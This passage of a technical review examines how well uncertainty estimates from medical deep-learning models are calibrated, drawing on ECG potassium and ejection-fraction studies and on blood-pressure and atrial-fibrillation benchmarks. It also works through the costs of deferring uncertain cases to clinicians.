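Upadhyay, Bade and colleagues (2023) had the opposite problem in *HypUC*, where the σ values were too large. They estimated blood potassium, ejection fraction, age and time until death from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They used over 8.9 million recordings from the Mayo Clinic in the United States. For potassium, they used 2.1 million recordings for training, 0.4 million for validation and 1.7 million for testing. Dangerous values are rare in such data, so the training loss gives more weight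 to errors on rare values.

After training, they corrected σ twice, first by variance scaling. The second correction divides the estimates into narrow ranges and scales σ in each range so that more than a chosen share of the errors fall within one σ. If that share is, for example, 95%, well above the 68% expected for a bell curve, the corrected σ is half the width of a 95% interval rather than a standard deviation.

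The results fit this explanation. Upadhyay and colleagues' nominal 95% interval extends only 0.82σ either side of the estimate, because they halve the multiplier of 1.645. If the errors were Gaussian and σ were correct, the interval would contain about 59% of true values, but it contained 91% of the ejection fractions and 94% of the potassium values.

These intervals had nearly the intended coverage but were too wide to be of much use. For ejection fraction they averaged 26 points, about the width of patient B's 90% interval. For potassium they averaged 3.1, apparently in millimoles per litre, about twice the width of the normal range of 3.5 to 5.0. With intervals that wide, a clinician can't tell whether most patients' potassium is normal.

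On ejection fraction, the negative log-likelihood was 4.28 after correction and 9.83 for an ordinary mean-variance network without correction. That looks like a large gain. But if Upadhyay and colleagues used the usual Gaussian formula with its constant, giving every patient the same σ, equal to the root mean squared error, would have scored 3.87. (At least one of their baseline results must also be wrong. The squared-error network for ejection fraction has a mean absolute error of 13.56 and a mean squared error of 171.37. The square root of the second figure is 13.09, which the first cannot exceed.)

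The σ values still helped to rank the recordings. Upadhyay and colleagues flagged recordings by the entropy of the predicted distribution, which for a Gaussian gives the same order as σ. They set the thresholds on validation recordings and applied them to the test recordings. The average error of the unflagged test recordings fell as they flagged more.

### New patients and new hospitals

Upadhyay and colleagues report the sizes of their training and test sets in recordings. People in their database average between three and four recordings each, and they don't specify whether all of one person's recordings stayed in the same set. Experiments on blood pressure show how much this can matter.

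In its *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026), the European measurement project QUMPHY compares confidence values for networks that estimate blood pressure from a light-based pulse sensor, the kind found in finger clips and smartwatches. Charlton, Strodthoff and Hegemann (2025) had already presented the same comparison in *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*. The data are ten-second signals from surgical patients, whose true blood pressure was measured by a sensor inside an artery.

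One test used signals from the same 1,293 patients as the training data, and the other used signals from 144 new patients. The table shows results for systolic pressure, the higher of the two standard readings, from the larger of two network designs. "One σ" means the interval within one standard deviation of the estimate, which should contain 68.3% of true values.

| Result | Same patients | New patients |
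|---|---|---|
| Average error if every estimate is the training median (mmHg) | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Average error of the deep ensemble (mmHg) | 8.6 | 12.3 |
| Ensemble's ENCE before correction | 10.3% | 4.1% |
| Ensemble's ENCE after scaling by one factor | 8.2% | 10.7% |
| One-σ coverage of a single network | 66% | 65% |
| One-σ coverage after conformal correction | 68% | 59% |

On new patients, the ensemble was only 17% more accurate than giving everyone the same estimate. Its ENCE was low even before correction, but QUMPHY found that σ matched individual errors poorly with every method.

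Both corrections made calibration worse on new patients. The report suggests that the recalibration patients may have differed too much from the test patients, but does not rule out a fault in how the corrections were implemented. A simpler possibility is chance, because the 16,200 recalibration signals came from only 45 people. If each person's signals all had similar errors, the set would provide little more information than 45 independent cases. Long-run coverage would then have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points around its target, so a shortfall of 9 points could occur by chance.

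QUMPHY's researchers also tested classification networks on detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Isotonic regression reduced an ensemble's overall calibration error from 7.4% to 5.0%, but the error rose from 18.6% to 26.4% among signals with the condition and from 1.3% to 18.2% among signals without it. The researchers conclude that such corrections do not account for calibration within each class.

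Some of that error would appear even with a perfectly calibrated network. Suppose it gives ten people a 70% chance of having the condition, and seven of them have it. If the patients are then grouped by whether they have the condition, 70% looks too low for the seven who do and too high for the three who don't. Grouping patients by recorded ejection fraction would cause the same problem in regression, but grouping them by age or scanner would not.

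Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, extended the blood-pressure test to data from other sources. They trained on the same 1,158 people as QUMPHY's new-patient test and used the same number of recalibration patients. They then tested on four outside datasets:

| Outside dataset | People | Signals | Average systolic pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
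| Sensors, from intensive care | 1,195 | 11,102 | 134 |
| UCI, from a hospital database | 10,793 | 410,596 | 132 |
| BCG, mostly healthy people in a laboratory | 40 | 3,063 | 121 |
| PPGBP, people with cardiovascular disease | 218 | 619 | 128 |

The average in the training database was 115. The outside signals were also shorter, at 2.1 or 5 seconds instead of ten.

Moulaeifard and colleagues compared deep ensembles of five networks with Monte Carlo dropout, training each with either the Gaussian likelihood or squared error. The ensembles gave more accurate estimates than dropout, but the advantage was clear mainly on the outside data. Networks trained on the likelihood gave the best uncertainty values after correction, while those trained on squared error needed correction before their uncertainty values were useful. Conformal prediction and scaling by a single factor were the most consistently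 helpful corrections.

That finding sits awkwardly with QUMPHY's, since the same corrections made calibration worse there. The two groups used different measures, which may explain part of the conflict. Moulaeifard and colleagues used the Winkler score. For an interval meant to contain a share 1 − α of true values, it is

width + (2/α) × distance by which the true value falls outside

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each mmHg between the true value and the nearest end of an interval that misses it adds 40 to the Winkler score. An interval 50 mmHg wide scores 50 if it contains the true value and 170 if it misses by 3 mmHg. A good average score doesn't guarantee the right coverage, because widening the intervals can lower the average by preventing a few large misses, even if it makes σ too large for most patients.

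Moulaeifard and colleagues also resampled individual signals rather than people to test which differences between methods could be due to chance. The 3,063 signals in the BCG dataset come from 40 people, about 77 each, so some of the reported differences could disappear in a different group of 40 people.

### Deferred cases and the clinicians who would take them

Of these studies, only the one by Moulaeifard and colleagues tested on entirely separate datasets, and none had a person take over the deferred cases.

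| Study | Test data | Threshold | Proposed use of uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | New patients, same dataset | Fixed on other patients | Simulation |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | Same clinic | Fixed on validation recordings | Review by human experts |
| Tan and colleagues | Random split of one public dataset | Several values, none fixed in advance | Alert to human experts |
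| Langner and colleagues | Same research collection | None fixed in advance | Alert to researchers or clinicians |
| QUMPHY | Same database, with and without new patients | Left to future work | Guidance for clinicians |
| Moulaeifard and colleagues | Four outside datasets | None | None specified |

The benefit of deferral depends on how well clinicians do on the deferred cases, which are likely to be harder than average for them too. Suppose the ejection-fraction network had the same results as Schneider and colleagues' ensemble. Out of 1,000 patients, it would give an estimate for 770 and fail on 70 of them. It would defer the other 230, including 69 on whom it would have failed. If clinicians failed on 5% of the deferred patients, total failures would drop from 139 to about 82. If they failed on 15%, the total would be about 105. If they failed on 30%, the total would still be 139, despite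 230 extra readings.

The workload is substantial even if the clinicians do well. Seven out of ten deferred patients would already have had an acceptable estimate.

Deferral rates from experiments may also differ from those in practice. For their heart attack classification test, Liu and colleagues kept all 6,183 discharge notes from patients who had had a heart attack, but only 7,622 of the 51,093 other notes. This selection raised the share of heart attack notes from 11% to 45%. A rule that deferred half the patients in this set could defer a very different share in an ordinary hospital.

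Their simple threshold was also limited because it measured uncertainty by how evenly the votes of 50 networks were divided. For 40% of patients the vote was unanimous, which gave an uncertainty of zero, so no threshold could defer them to a clinician, even if all 50 networks were wrong.

Much less is known about how clinicians respond to a stated uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 studies, 24 on medical images and many on classification. It found that researchers had rarely used uncertainty estimates to build trust among patients, caregivers or clinicians. Upadhyay and colleagues call for protocols to help physicians make decisions when a prediction comes with an uncertainty value, and they planned a prospective clinical study of their potassium method.

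Seeing the interval could improve or worsen a clinician's judgement. She might read patient B's blurred video more carefully because the interval is wide, but she might also accept a wrong estimate for patient C, the six-year-old, because the interval is narrow. None of the six regression studies measured either effect.

A hospital could test the first effect by showing clinicians the network's estimate for every deferred patient and adding σ for a randomly chosen half. Suppose the clinicians failed on 20% of patients without σ and 10% with it. The hospital would need about 200 deferred patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the network deferred 23% of patients, the same share as the segments deferred by Schneider and colleagues' ensemble, the hospital would need about 1,700 patients to find those 400. Testing the second effect would also require clinicians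 to assess patients whom the network had not deferred.
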